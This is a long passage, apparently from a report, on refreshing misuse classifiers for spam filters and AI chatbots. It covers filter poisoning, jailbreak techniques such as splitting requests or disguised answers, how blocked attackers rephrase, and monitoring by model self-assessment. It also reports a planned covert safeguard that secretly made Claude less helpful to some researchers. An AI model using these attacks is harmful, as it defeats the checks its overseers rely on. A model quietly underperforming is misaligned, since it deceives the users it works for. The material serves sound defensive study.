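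Reports are also scarce. Many Gmail users reported spam rarely or never, and people who downloaded their mail into another program may not have had a button for reporting it. Li and colleagues cite a website that asked the public to submit spam texts and received 85 in two months.

Retraining can make a filter worse if the provider treats unreported messages as legitimate. Suppose 1,000 copies of a new spam message get past the filter and 300 recipients report it. The next version will then train on 700 copies labelled legitimate and 300 labelled spam. Taylor and colleagues warn of this problem for any new campaign that fewer than half the recipients report. The provider could instead label all 1,000 copies as spam, but the same rule would also block newsletters that some subscribers report and most want.

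Wrongly blocked mail is even harder to correct, because many people rarely check their spam folder. Google could have encouraged them to look by sorting the folder by spam score, but it saw a risk that spammers would send test messages to their own accounts to learn how the messages scored.

### False reports

Spammers can also file reports. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, describes advanced groups reporting huge numbers of spam emails to Gmail as "not spam" to make the next version of the filter let more through. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein recommends limiting how many training examples each user can contribute.

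An attacker can also corrupt a filter without a single false label. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a filter that gives each word a score based on

s / (s + h),

where s is the share of spam messages that contain the word and h is the share of legitimate messages that do. Suppose the filter trains on 5,000 messages of each kind, and "Thursday" appears in 100 legitimate messages and 10 spam ones. Its score is 0.002 / 0.022, or about 0.09. The attacker now sends 101 emails that each contain an entire dictionary. They really are spam, and the user correctly labels them so. At the next retraining, "Thursday" appears in 111 of 5,101 spam messages, and its score rises to 0.52. The same happens to thousands of other ordinary words.

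With about 1% of such emails in its training data, SpamBayes misclassified so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing by keeping the filter. But this crude version of the attack is easy to spot, because when the attack emails made up 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other mail together. Nelson and colleagues also greatly reduced the damage by testing how each email affects the filter and leaving out any that make it much worse.

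To test how false reports would affect their text-message filter, Li and colleagues added ordinary tweets to the training data, labeled as spam. When these tweets made up 1% of the spam examples, recall fell from 99.53% to 98.11%. At 45%, it was still 97.86%, so some of the first drop may be chance variation between training runs. The legitimate test messages were old texts rather than tweets, so the test could easily have missed an increase in false alarms on messages like the mislabeled tweets.

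A targeted version of the attack worked much better. Li and colleagues inserted a brand name, such as "google", into harmless tweets and labelled them as spam. With 1% poisoned examples (about 640 messages), the filter flagged up to 54% of other harmless tweets containing the name, while its overall accuracy fell by only about 1.6 points. The filter already tended to flag tweets, so it might have flagged some of these even after retraining on clean data. But it flagged nearly all of them once more than 15% of the examples were poisoned, which suggests that the poison was the main cause. The attack also worked when the researchers added the brand name to real spam, where a reviewer checking the labels would have found them correct.

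If an operator retrains every night on user reports, such an attack would take effect by the next morning. Checking the reports first delays updates but makes the classifier harder to corrupt.

### Who complains to a chatbot company?

Someone who gets working malware from a chatbot has no reason to report it, but a student may well complain if the classifier blocks their biology homework. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes the safeguards for Claude Opus 4, accordingly includes a plan to collect user feedback on false positives. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says that people can appeal the company's penalties and that the company reviews those appeals.

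Suppose a classifier screens 100,000 messages, catches 90 violations, misses 10 and wrongly flags 999 acceptable messages. If 5% of the people it wrongly flagged complain, the operator receives about 50 complaints, and none about the 10 misses. An operator who judged the classifier by complaints alone would conclude that it had improved every time it became more lenient.

Users whom the classifier rightly blocked can complain too. If half of those 90 users do, they account for 45 of the 95 complaints. Retraining on every complaint as an example of acceptable use would then mislabel 45 violations as harmless, much as the spammers tried to get their spam mislabeled in Gmail. Someone has to check each complaint against the policy before it is used for retraining.

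CyberScoop's coverage of Claude Sonnet 4.5 quotes Anthropic as saying it had cut false positives tenfold since first describing these safeguards. A higher threshold could explain this as easily as a better classifier, so the figure means little without recall over the same period.

Some kinds of harm are more likely to be reported. A user may report a hateful response they didn't ask for, and a scam victim may contact the AI company. But the victim usually doesn't know which chatbot the scammer used, let alone which conversation.

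### Other sources of labels

Staff can review the conversations that a classifier flags. They can read the whole exchange and consult the policy, so their labels should be better than a user's click. But because they see only flagged conversations, they can correct false positives but not missed violations. Retraining on these corrections alone therefore tends to make the classifier more lenient, as retraining on complaints does.

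An operator can find misses by running a stronger classifier over stored conversations. Anthropic's offline monitors can use more computing power than its real-time classifiers because they don't have to keep up with a live chat. The company uses them to estimate how often the real-time classifiers miss violations and raise false alarms. Privacy rules and deletion schedules limit which conversations are available to relabel. If the conversations still exist, the method can also cover traffic that a company ran with a real-time filter switched off, such as the chats reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

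A search of stored records can still miss incidents if the operator leaves out the records that contain them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. Staff scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which they believed the model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. A fourth turned up later in transcripts the search had left out. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first pass selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

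These were internal records rather than users' chats, but the method would work for both. The first pass reduced the transcripts for Claude to review by 98%, but it could have filtered out an incident that left none of the signs it checked for.

Bug bounties pay outsiders to find jailbreaks, and can reveal attacks that every existing detector misses. But researchers look for whatever earns a reward. Anthropic's 2025 programme used test questions related to biological weapons, its main concern at the time, so it would have produced few examples of fraud. A bounty also doesn't show how many real users have found the same jailbreak.

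Threat intelligence supplies examples from people who mean harm. Anthropic hires companies to monitor public forums and black markets for jailbreaks, and its own investigators trace organised misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm, and says the company used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. A single investigation might yield thousands of violating conversations, but they may all use the same few scripts. Investigators are also much less likely to notice someone who works alone and never discusses the misuse online.

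Synthetic examples, like those used to train Constitutional Classifiers, require no real traffic. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes a classifier that detected 94.8% of nuclear weapons queries in a preliminary test on synthetic data, with no false positives. It labelled 96.2% of all examples correctly, which implies that about 73% of them were weapons queries. Almost all real messages are harmless, so even a low false positive rate could produce many false alarms. A test with no false alarms on 300 harmless examples would still be compatible with a false positive rate of 1%.

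OpenAI had mixed results with synthetic data. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report that early versions of the company's moderation classifier rated the phrase "black women" as hateful. They added 69,000 examples built from templates, in which the same insult applied either to a group of people or to an object such as a blanket. The classifier's score on hateful content, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, rose from 0.417 to 0.551. But when they added a much larger set of generated examples without checking the labels, performance got worse. By then they had a lot of carefully labelled real data, and they suspect that errors in the synthetic labels confused the model.

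Generated examples can fill a gap that the operator already knows about. They can't show which new kind of misuse began last week.

### Asking the guarded model

Anthropic has also started asking the guarded model itself to assess conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that requests this assessment in a short instruction added after each of Claude's responses. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and gives a one-sentence reason.

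As with an activation probe, this takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026), a Chinese news report on the system, reports that the added computation is under 2%.

With Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of those it labelled high priority, at a false positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement between two models, so violations that both fail to flag aren't counted as misses. Some of the "false positives" could also be violations that the stronger classifier missed.

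When violations are rare, most of these flags will be wrong, so they make poor training labels. They're much more useful for choosing which conversations to examine next. Suppose the stronger classifier would flag 100 conversations in a million. Self-assessment would flag 78 of those and about 10,000 others, so the stronger classifier could find the 78 by checking about 10,000 conversations instead of a million.

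O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that a jailbreak that gets the model to cooperate may also affect the model's assessment of the conversation. A separate classifier may understand less of the conversation, but the attacker hasn't been working to persuade it.

Some evidence supports this worry. According to 凤凰网, using self-assessment to block attacks in real time lowered the attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because attackers could notice what triggered a block and try again with different wording. Anthropic therefore runs the assessment in the background, where the user gets no sign of the result. This removes the attackers' feedback, but it doesn't help if the jailbreak has also fooled the assessment.

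Still, Zhang and colleagues say that since June the system has revealed large-scale misuse that no other method had identified, and that it has helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. 凤凰网 reports that the system traced more than 100,000 violations involving child abuse to a single customer. Self-assessment is therefore a useful addition, although we can't tell from these discoveries how much misuse it still misses.

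A language model may also cope better with new subjects than an ordinary classifier. In one experiment that 凤凰网 describes, Anthropic removed all examples of fraud from the training data for the assessments, and the model still caught at least 80% of fraud. Its earlier training had presumably included a great deal about fraud. Sangfor's classifier, by contrast, did badly on several new threats until the company trained it on examples of them. Model size seems to matter a lot, since recall rose from about 16% with the smallest of four models to 96% with the largest.

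### Finding rare violations

The simplest unbiased method is to label a random sample of traffic, but this takes a lot of work when violations are rare. If one message in 10,000 is a violation, an operator has to label about a million messages to find 100. At a minute each, that is more than eight years of full-time work for one person.

This prevalence is realistic for some subjects. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of sampled prompts and hateful threats in 0.017%. At those rates, finding 100 examples would take about 250,000 labels for self-harm and 590,000 for hateful threats.

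An operator can find violations much faster by labelling more of the messages that a classifier scores highly. To estimate how many there are in all the traffic, it then has to correct for the uneven sampling. If message i had a probability πᵢ of being chosen, each violation found counts as 1/πᵢ violations:

estimated total = sum of 1/πᵢ over the violations found.

The table shows an invented example with a million messages and 100 violations.

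| Classifier score | Messages | Violations among them | Share labelled | Violations found on average | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,000 | 70 | all | 70 | 1 |
| Middle | 9,000 | 20 | 1 in 3 | 6.7 | 3 |
| Low | 990,000 | 10 | 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 100 |

The operator labels 13,900 messages and finds about 77 violations. At that rate, finding 100 violations takes about 18,000 labels instead of a million. Eight people could label that many messages in a week, so the operator could retrain every month on fresh labels.

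On average, the weighted estimate is exactly right, at 70 + 20 + 10 = 100. But the operator learns very little about the low-scoring group from a single sample. About nine times in ten, the sample contains no low-scoring violations, and the classifier seems to give every violation a middle or high score. Otherwise the sample usually contains one, which counts as 100, and the classifier appears to miss more than half of all violations when it actually misses 10%.

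If the 9,900 low-scoring messages contain no violations, the operator can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 300 remain among the 990,000. With 90 violations in the other two groups, the classifier's recall could be anywhere from 23% to 100%. To find even ten low-scoring violations, the operator would have to label nearly all of the remaining messages, which brings the total back to about a million labels.

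These low-scoring violations matter most for deciding when to refresh, because they include the new attacks that the classifier can't recognise. Sampling by score provides plenty of training examples with little labelling effort, but it is a poor way to discover that the classifier has started to fail.

To choose messages for labeling, Markov and colleagues at OpenAI took some at random, some with high scores, and some with scores close to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. About 40% of the messages chosen by score contained undesired content, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. For rare categories, choosing by score found up to 22 times as many examples as random sampling. A new attack that scored near zero could enter the data only through the random sample.

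A second detector of a different type can help with such attacks. Suppose a text classifier finds 80 violations, self-assessment finds 60, and 48 appear in both lists. The text classifier has then found 80% of the violations that self-assessment found. If the two detectors' mistakes are independent, it has probably found about 80% of all violations, which suggests a total of 100. The two lists together contain 92, so both detectors missed about 8. But if the same disguise gets past both detectors, their mistakes aren't independent and the number missed is higher.

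Violations also tend to come from the same people, which makes them easier to find. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic groups the self-assessment flags by customer every night and passes accounts with several urgent flags to its staff. A single flag is weak evidence when most flags are wrong, but 40 on one account in a day justify a review. This method is better at finding persistent offenders than someone who asks a single dangerous question. It can also wrongly pick out a security school, whose harmless exercises may all trigger the same false alarm.

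For training, 100,000 violations from one customer are far less useful than 100,000 from different people. Markov and colleagues handled this kind of imbalance by sampling each group of messages in proportion to the square root of its size. A group of 10,000 messages then gets ten times as many places in the training data as a group of 100, rather than a hundred times as many.

### How often do the people who label agree?

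Careful sampling doesn't help much if the labels are wrong, and human reviewers also produce false positives. If one message in 10,000 is a violation, a reviewer who wrongly flags one acceptable message in 500 would find at most 100 real violations in a million random messages and add about 2,000 false ones. A second reviewer would need to check only the roughly 2,100 flagged messages, but wouldn't find the violations that the first reviewer missed.

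Experts also disagree about what is acceptable. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that psychiatrists and psychologists agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether responses to people in mental distress were desirable.

Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

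If two clinicians each approve half of the responses, they will agree 50% of the time by chance, and an observed agreement of 74% gives a kappa of 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement. If each approves 80%, chance agreement is 68%, and the same observed agreement gives a kappa of only 0.19. The clinicians judged responses chosen to be difficult, so reviewers would probably agree more often on ordinary traffic, but a classifier's threshold usually falls among the difficult cases.

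When violations are rare, two reviewers can agree on almost every message without agreeing on a single violation. If each marks 10 messages out of 10,000 as violations and they choose completely different ones, they still agree on 99.8% of the messages. Markov and colleagues therefore stopped relying on plain agreement when auditing their annotators. For each category, an auditor checked 10 messages that annotators had labelled as undesired and 10 that the classifier had rated as probably undesired. The second group could reveal violations that the annotators had missed, but only if the classifier had detected them.

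They also searched the existing training data for wrong labels. They split the data in half, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other. They listed the examples where the model disagreed with the label, and auditors checked a sample. If more than 30% of the sample was mislabelled, annotators relabelled the whole list. The human check is important because a model may also disagree with a correct label on an attack it has never seen.

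Evidence on how well automated judges agree with people is much thinner. OpenAI's automated grader rated 92% of the new GPT-5 model's responses to difficult mental health conversations as compliant, compared with 27% for the previous version. Clinicians found 39% fewer undesired responses from the new model than from GPT-4o, an older model. Both results show an improvement, but they compare different pairs of models, and OpenAI doesn't report how often the grader and the clinicians agreed on the same responses. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* says the company uses its models to grade Claude's responses in safety tests, with people checking the grades, but doesn't say how often the models and people agree.

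Disagreement of this size can look like drift. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thinking or intent, and warned that small changes in how it measures such rare events can noticeably change the result. If the share rises to 0.06% next month, users may have changed, or a new team of reviewers may be stricter. An operator can check by mixing some of last month's messages into the new batch without telling the reviewers. If they flag more of those messages than last month's reviewers did, at least part of the rise comes from the reviewers.

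## What happens to a classifier when the policy changes?

When a policy is revised, some of the correct labels change on the day the new policy takes effect, even though the traffic stays the same. This sudden label drift immediately makes a classifier trained on the old labels less accurate, and most monitoring methods don't reveal the drop.

### A worked example

Suppose a company forbids its chatbot to help with growing dangerous viruses, then extends the ban to laboratory advice on growing any virus. The chatbot receives a million messages a month, and 500 of them ask for the newly forbidden advice. The classifier learned under the old policy to let such messages through, so assume it misses all 500.

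| | Old policy | New policy, same classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Violations missed | 100 | 600 |
| Miss rate | 10% | 40% |
| Acceptable messages wrongly flagged | 999 | 999 |
| Errors as a share of all messages | 0.11% | 0.16% |

When the policy changes, a classifier's miss rate rises by 30 percentage points in a day. By comparison, Piet and colleagues' jailbreak detector lost about 5 points in nine months without retraining.

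A drift detector that compares messages or scores finds no difference, because neither has changed. The number of flags stays the same too, and users who get the newly forbidden advice won't complain. New labels would reveal the problem, but only if the reviewers apply the new policy.

Self-training would add 500 more examples labeled under the old rule to the training data every month. Regression tests can also mislead the operator. If the test set still has its old labels, a new version that correctly flags the virus questions will seem to raise more false alarms, and the operator may decide not to release it.

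### Relabelling and retraining

Before retraining, the operator has to correct the stored training data. Suppose it contains 5,000 violations and 45,000 acceptable messages, and 1,500 of the acceptable ones ask for the newly forbidden advice. The revision only extends the ban, so the 5,000 violations keep their labels, but any of the other 45,000 labels could now be wrong. Checking them all at a minute each would take one person about 19 weeks. If a language model picked out 4,000 messages that included 95% of the affected ones, checking only those would take less than two weeks and leave 75 wrong labels.

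Relaxing a rule takes less work, because only the 5,000 violations need checking. If reviewers record the subject of each message as well as the verdict, the operator could later change all 1,500 labels at once, as long as the revised rule divides subjects the same way.

CoPE (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) is a small model for applying written policies, and its training data required many revisions.

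The researchers wrote several versions of each policy, for example by removing one group from the list that a hate speech rule protects. An automated tool labelled the same texts under each version, and people checked only those whose labels differed. This saves a lot of reading, but people never check a text that the tool mislabels the same way under every version.

An operator also can't relabel messages it has deleted. Anthropic keeps traffic on Fable 5 and similarly capable models for 30 days and then deletes it in almost all cases.

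Ahmed, Qin and Huang (2026), who work at Meta, estimate in *Summarize, Judge, Refine* that collecting data, labelling it and retraining typically takes weeks for each policy change. They note that large platforms have hundreds of policies that keep changing.

*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a policy revision hurt a classifier's performance. Twenty moderators sorted 50,000 posts from the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu into four risk levels, based on how much the posts stirred up hostility between men and women. Adding exceptions to the policy changed the correct labels of 10,000 posts. A fine-tuned language model's recall, averaged over the four levels, fell from 76.6% to 65.6%. That is roughly what we would expect if the model had kept applying the old policy. It would still get about 77% of the unchanged posts right, which is 62% of all posts, and a few of its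 old mistakes would match the new labels.

The researchers' own system finds the 16 most similar posts in a library of 40,000 labelled ones and lets those that are similar enough vote on the label. After they corrected the library, its average recall was 82.8%, compared with 83.9% before the policy changed, so corrected labels can restore most of the lost accuracy without any retraining. This system had the advantage of the new labels, so the comparison doesn't show that it would beat a retrained classifier.

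### Regenerating the training data

An operator that trains its classifier on synthetic data can rewrite its descriptions of permitted and forbidden content and generate new examples. Anthropic did this to narrow Fable 5's biology restrictions. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that staff spent several weeks rewriting the rules with advice from internal and external experts, then produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked it. The update came out about two months after the model's launch and reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests.

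Generating examples may be quick, but people still have to decide what the new policy should prohibit. Anthropic also says it checked that the classifier would still generally catch harmful requests and research that could be used for good or harm. It gives no recall figure, so we can't tell how many more violations now get through.

Synthetic examples are especially useful when a policy revision forbids something and the operator has no stored examples of it. Ahmed and colleagues tested this on misleading advertisements. One model summarised each advertisement and the web page it linked to, and another judged the summaries. The researchers created violations by having a language model insert false promises and contradictions into summaries of honest advertisements. A classifier trained without any real violations came within 0.2% of the F1 score of one trained on the full data.

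However, most of the labels in the full data came from a larger model, so a classifier trained on careful human labels might have done better than both. The researchers had also trained the summarising model to include details that mattered under the current policy. After a policy revision, its summaries might leave out details that the new rule depends on.

### Giving the classifier the new policy

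When the policy changes, the operator of a prompted classifier only has to replace the policy text. OpenAI tested its downloadable prompted classifiers in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). It gave them several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the verdicts on all of them were right. The larger model was correct 46.3% of the time and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for the much larger GPT-5 and 52.2% for OpenAI's internal tool, Safety Reasoner.

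These scores sound worse than they are, because a model that judged ten policies independently, with 93% accuracy on each, would score only about 48%. The models did better on a simpler test, with F1 scores of 82.9% on a moderation dataset that OpenAI released in 2022. OpenAI had to adapt one of its current policies for that test because the policy had changed since people labelled the data.

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) independently tested the larger model on 1,000 conversations. Each conversation came with three policies of increasing difficulty, and the model had to list exactly which rules it broke. The easiest policy had about 16 separate rules. The next added exceptions and conditions, and the hardest expressed similar rules in an invented vocabulary, so that models couldn't rely on familiar ideas of harm. The table shows the percentage of conversations with a completely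 correct list.

| | Separate rules | With exceptions and conditions | Invented vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |

OpenAI's safeguard model could apply many of the rules that had exceptions, but not when it had to handle nearly 30 at once. Checking them one at a time would take nearly 30 runs per conversation, which is too expensive for most traffic. The test is also harder than ordinary moderation, where the operator usually needs to know only whether a message breaks any rule. Real revisions seldom replace a policy's whole vocabulary, but they often add exceptions. In the test, models tended to apply an exception because of one phrase and overlook other details that ruled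 it out.

Even an outdated classifier can have higher recall than a general model that is given the new policy. In the Xiaohongshu test, a language model that received the policy in its prompt, without further training, had an average recall of about 50% before the revision and 46% after it. Its recall fell much less than the fine-tuned model's, but the fine-tuned model still had a recall of 65.6% after the revision.

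Another limitation is the computing power required. OpenAI says that safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some recent launches. To reduce this, it uses smaller classifiers to select the messages that Safety Reasoner checks.

### Does the classifier follow the new text?

A model may have learned during training what harmful content usually looks like, and flag it even if the current policy doesn't forbid it. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested for this by taking conversations that broke a rule and deleting that rule from the policy, which changed the correct verdict to "safe".

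When the policy changed, Qwen3-4B, a small general language model, changed its verdict 64% of the time, or 82% when it reasoned step by step first. DynaGuard-8B, a model trained specifically to apply supplied policies, changed its verdict only 36% of the time. If an operator lifted a ban, DynaGuard might therefore keep flagging most of the messages that the ban used to cover. DynaGuard's accuracy also fell from 81.7% to 74.2% when the researchers reordered the rules.

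When the researchers removed every rule, all three models passed nearly everything, so the policy did have some effect. The presence of a list of bans seems to have mattered more than what was on it. However, Li and colleagues were promoting their own classifier, and they didn't run this test on OpenAI's safeguard models.

Better training may help classifiers apply new policies. Chakrabarti and colleagues trained CoPE on the same texts with opposite labels under different policies, so it couldn't succeed by memorising which texts were bad. On policies held out of training, its F1 scores included 91% for hate speech and 73% for harassment, and it took less than 0.2 seconds per verdict. But those policies covered the same subjects as the training policies, so the test doesn't show how CoPE would handle an unfamiliar subject. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes CoPE.

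Small changes in a policy's wording can also affect verdicts. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) gave general language models a safety policy and records of what AI agents had done. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of the verdicts, and all but one of the 516 changes went in the right direction, so these models did respond to the policy's meaning.

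But they also responded to changes that left the policy's meaning intact. Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy changed up to 9.1% of one model's verdicts, beyond the changes from repeating the same prompt. Adding details such as version numbers and review notes changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, though some of those changes were probably due to chance. A larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no extra changes when the researchers reworded the policy.

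Verdicts on harmless chatbot messages probably depend much less on the policy's wording than verdicts on these records, many of which were deliberately ambiguous. But even a small effect could matter. In the virus example, the revision should change the verdict on 500 messages in a million. If the new wording accidentally changed 0.1% of all verdicts, that would add another 1,000. Before switching, an operator should run the classifier with the old and new policy texts on the same stored messages and check whether verdicts change outside the part of the policy it meant to revise.

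### Revisions at AI companies

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models. The company added a safeguard against requests for help developing advanced language models, such as building the systems that train them. According to the launch document quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the safeguard would make Claude less effective by methods such as altering the prompt, and users would not be told when it was active. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

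AI researchers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. The company warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop these restrictions entirely.

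Making a safeguard visible can require a refresh even when the same requests remain forbidden and there is no label drift in the strict sense. This is because visibility changes the consequences of a flag. Researchers who know about a false alarm can complain, which gives the operator labels to check. People trying to get around the safeguard also learn which prompts fail, so the classifier may have to cover more variations. Both are reasons to reconsider the threshold, but a drift detector wouldn't have picked up either the day after launch.

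Other revisions change the labels, as Anthropic's biology changes in June and August did. OpenAI often launches a model with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks, so its operators can expect a revision soon after a launch. Sometimes the categories change as well. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) notes that Meta's Llama Guard classifiers went from 6 categories of harm to 13. An operator that stored only the old category names would have to re-examine many of the messages.

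### Spam has policies too

The rules that spam filters apply also change over time and vary by region. Since 2024, Gmail has required large senders to prove that their mail comes from the domain it claims and to let recipients unsubscribe with one click. US law generally allows advertising email until the recipient opts out, while European rules usually require consent first. But a provider can check compliance with many sender rules from a message's headers, without retraining the model that classifies the message's text.

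Email recipients decide much of what counts as spam. Their tastes change more gradually than a policy can, and their spam reports supply new labels as they do. A chatbot company decides what violates its usage policy, so it can change the correct label for every user on the same day, and no user's click supplies the new one. The difference is one of degree, because email providers also make sudden changes and chatbot users' complaints can influence a policy.

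Because the company controls when its policy changes, it can prepare in advance. If relabelling and retraining take five weeks, it can start five weeks before the new policy takes effect. If the change is urgent, it can use a prompted classifier for the affected subject until the retrained one is ready. OpenAI does something similar for biology, where a small classifier selects messages on the subject and Safety Reasoner applies the detailed policy. The small classifier only identifies the subject, so it doesn't need retraining when the line between acceptable and forbidden biology moves.

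Operators should refresh a classifier whenever the policy changes, even if they retrained it a week earlier and no drift detector has raised an alarm.

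## How quickly can a classifier be updated after a new attack?

The formula for the retraining interval uses the average miss rate, which is a poor guide when one jailbreak can get someone help with something as dangerous as a chemical weapon. Suppose people make 10,000 violating attempts a month and the classifier misses 1% of them, spread across many people and subjects. Then one person finds a universal jailbreak and uses it to ask 50 questions about a single weapon, and the model answers 45 of them. The miss rate rises only to about 1.4%, but those 45 answers could do more harm than the other 100 misses combined.

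To limit the harm from such an attack, the operator has to shorten the exposure time, the period during which the jailbreak works for people who would misuse it:

exposure time = time to discover the attack + time to build a fix + time to deploy it.

If nobody at the company knows about a new jailbreak, scheduled retraining does little to shorten the delay before the classifier catches it, because the new training data probably won't contain any correctly labelled examples of the jailbreak.

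### Discovering the attack

Spammers can't keep a campaign secret, because they have to send a lot of mail to make money. They may change the content every hour, but if a million people receive it and one in 1,000 reports it, the provider still gets 1,000 reports. Someone who wants an AI model's help to build a weapon needs to send far fewer messages and won't report any of them.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes that an amateur trying to make such a weapon would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. That would give Anthropic time to notice a jailbreak, and even a late fix would cut off the help partway through. But if a few answers are enough, the attacker could get them before Anthropic notices the jailbreak. Anthropic accepts that its protection is weaker in that case.

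Automatic alarms also tend to need many examples before they go off. Sangfor's system measures how much each conversation differs in meaning from the ten most similar examples in the training data. It then groups the most unusual conversations by similarity. Ming and colleagues explain that a group reaches Sangfor's staff only once it has at least 30 conversations, which filters out noise but would also hide one person asking 25 questions. Sangfor learns of new harmful subjects mainly from customers, such as a bank that noticed requests for help with gambling. For new jailbreak techniques, its staff rely on customer feedback, their own test attacks, research papers and security forums.

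Some attacks also look too ordinary to trigger an update. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a classifier that retrains itself when it receives unusual-looking prompts. Its developers found that an existing classifier, Llama Guard, caught only 12% to 50% of jailbreaks in three unfamiliar styles. But when Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard on two new kinds of misinformation, it never detected anything unusual because the text read like normal conversation.

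Anthropic pays outsiders to report universal jailbreaks, with rewards of $1,500 to $26,000 at the time of its 2025 report. If a good one takes 50 hours to find, the top reward comes to $520 an hour. A black-market buyer might pay more, so Anthropic has its threat intelligence vendors look for such sales. The company thinks an attacker is unlikely to find a jailbreak long before everyone else searching for one. That seems reasonable when many people are searching, but a jailbreak that its finder keeps private could still work for a long time.

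### Making jailbreaks harder to find

Operators can also reduce exposure by making jailbreaks rarer. Anthropic mainly does this with the Constitutional Classifiers of Sharma and colleagues, which are trained on synthetic examples generated from a written list of uses called the "constitution". For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic divided the list into prohibited uses, clearly acceptable uses, and uses that may be legitimate but are relevant to the threat.

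The original system had one classifier for the prompt and another for the response. Anthropic tested a version of this system in a public contest with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 participants who got an answer to the first question, only four got answers to all eight. Those four took at least 33 hours each and 50 hours on average.

Even participants who had answers to seven questions needed at least three more hours for the eighth. An automated grader gave them feedback throughout, and they needed at least 40 rounds of feedback for the sixth question. A real attacker wouldn't have that grader and might not know whether an answer was correct.

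However, the contest may overstate how well the deployed system resists attack. Anthropic deployed smaller classifiers and aimed for fewer false positives, both of which could make jailbreaks easier to find. The 50-hour figure is also an average over only four people, and a group with automated tools might be much faster.

Later tests revealed two weaknesses in the original design. Attackers could split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces, or get the model to answer in disguised language that the response classifier couldn't interpret without seeing the prompt. These tricks also made the model less capable, with two such attacks reducing Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 32% and 49%. But the difference between the two suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

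Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic responded by replacing the prompt classifier with one that reads the prompt and response together. To reduce compute, they then put a lighter classifier in front of it, and later replaced the lighter classifier with an activation probe. In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores to determine whether to block the response.

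The table compares the four designs. A serious jailbreak here means one that got answers to more than five of the eight questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Computing cost (original = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
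| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost fell greatly, but the evidence for better protection is weaker than it looks. At the original system's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average in 198,000 attempts, but they would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The rewards and questions also changed between tests.

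Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. Nobody in the reward programme found one for the third design either, but experts outside the programme later did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Finding no jailbreak in such a programme therefore shows only that one is hard to find, and an operator still needs a way to respond when someone finds one.

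### Building the fix

Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed to fix a jailbreak by training on variations of it:

1. The operator observes one or a few examples of a new jailbreak.
2. A language model writes many variations of them. Peng and colleagues call this "proliferation".
3. Engineers retrain the classifier to block these variations.
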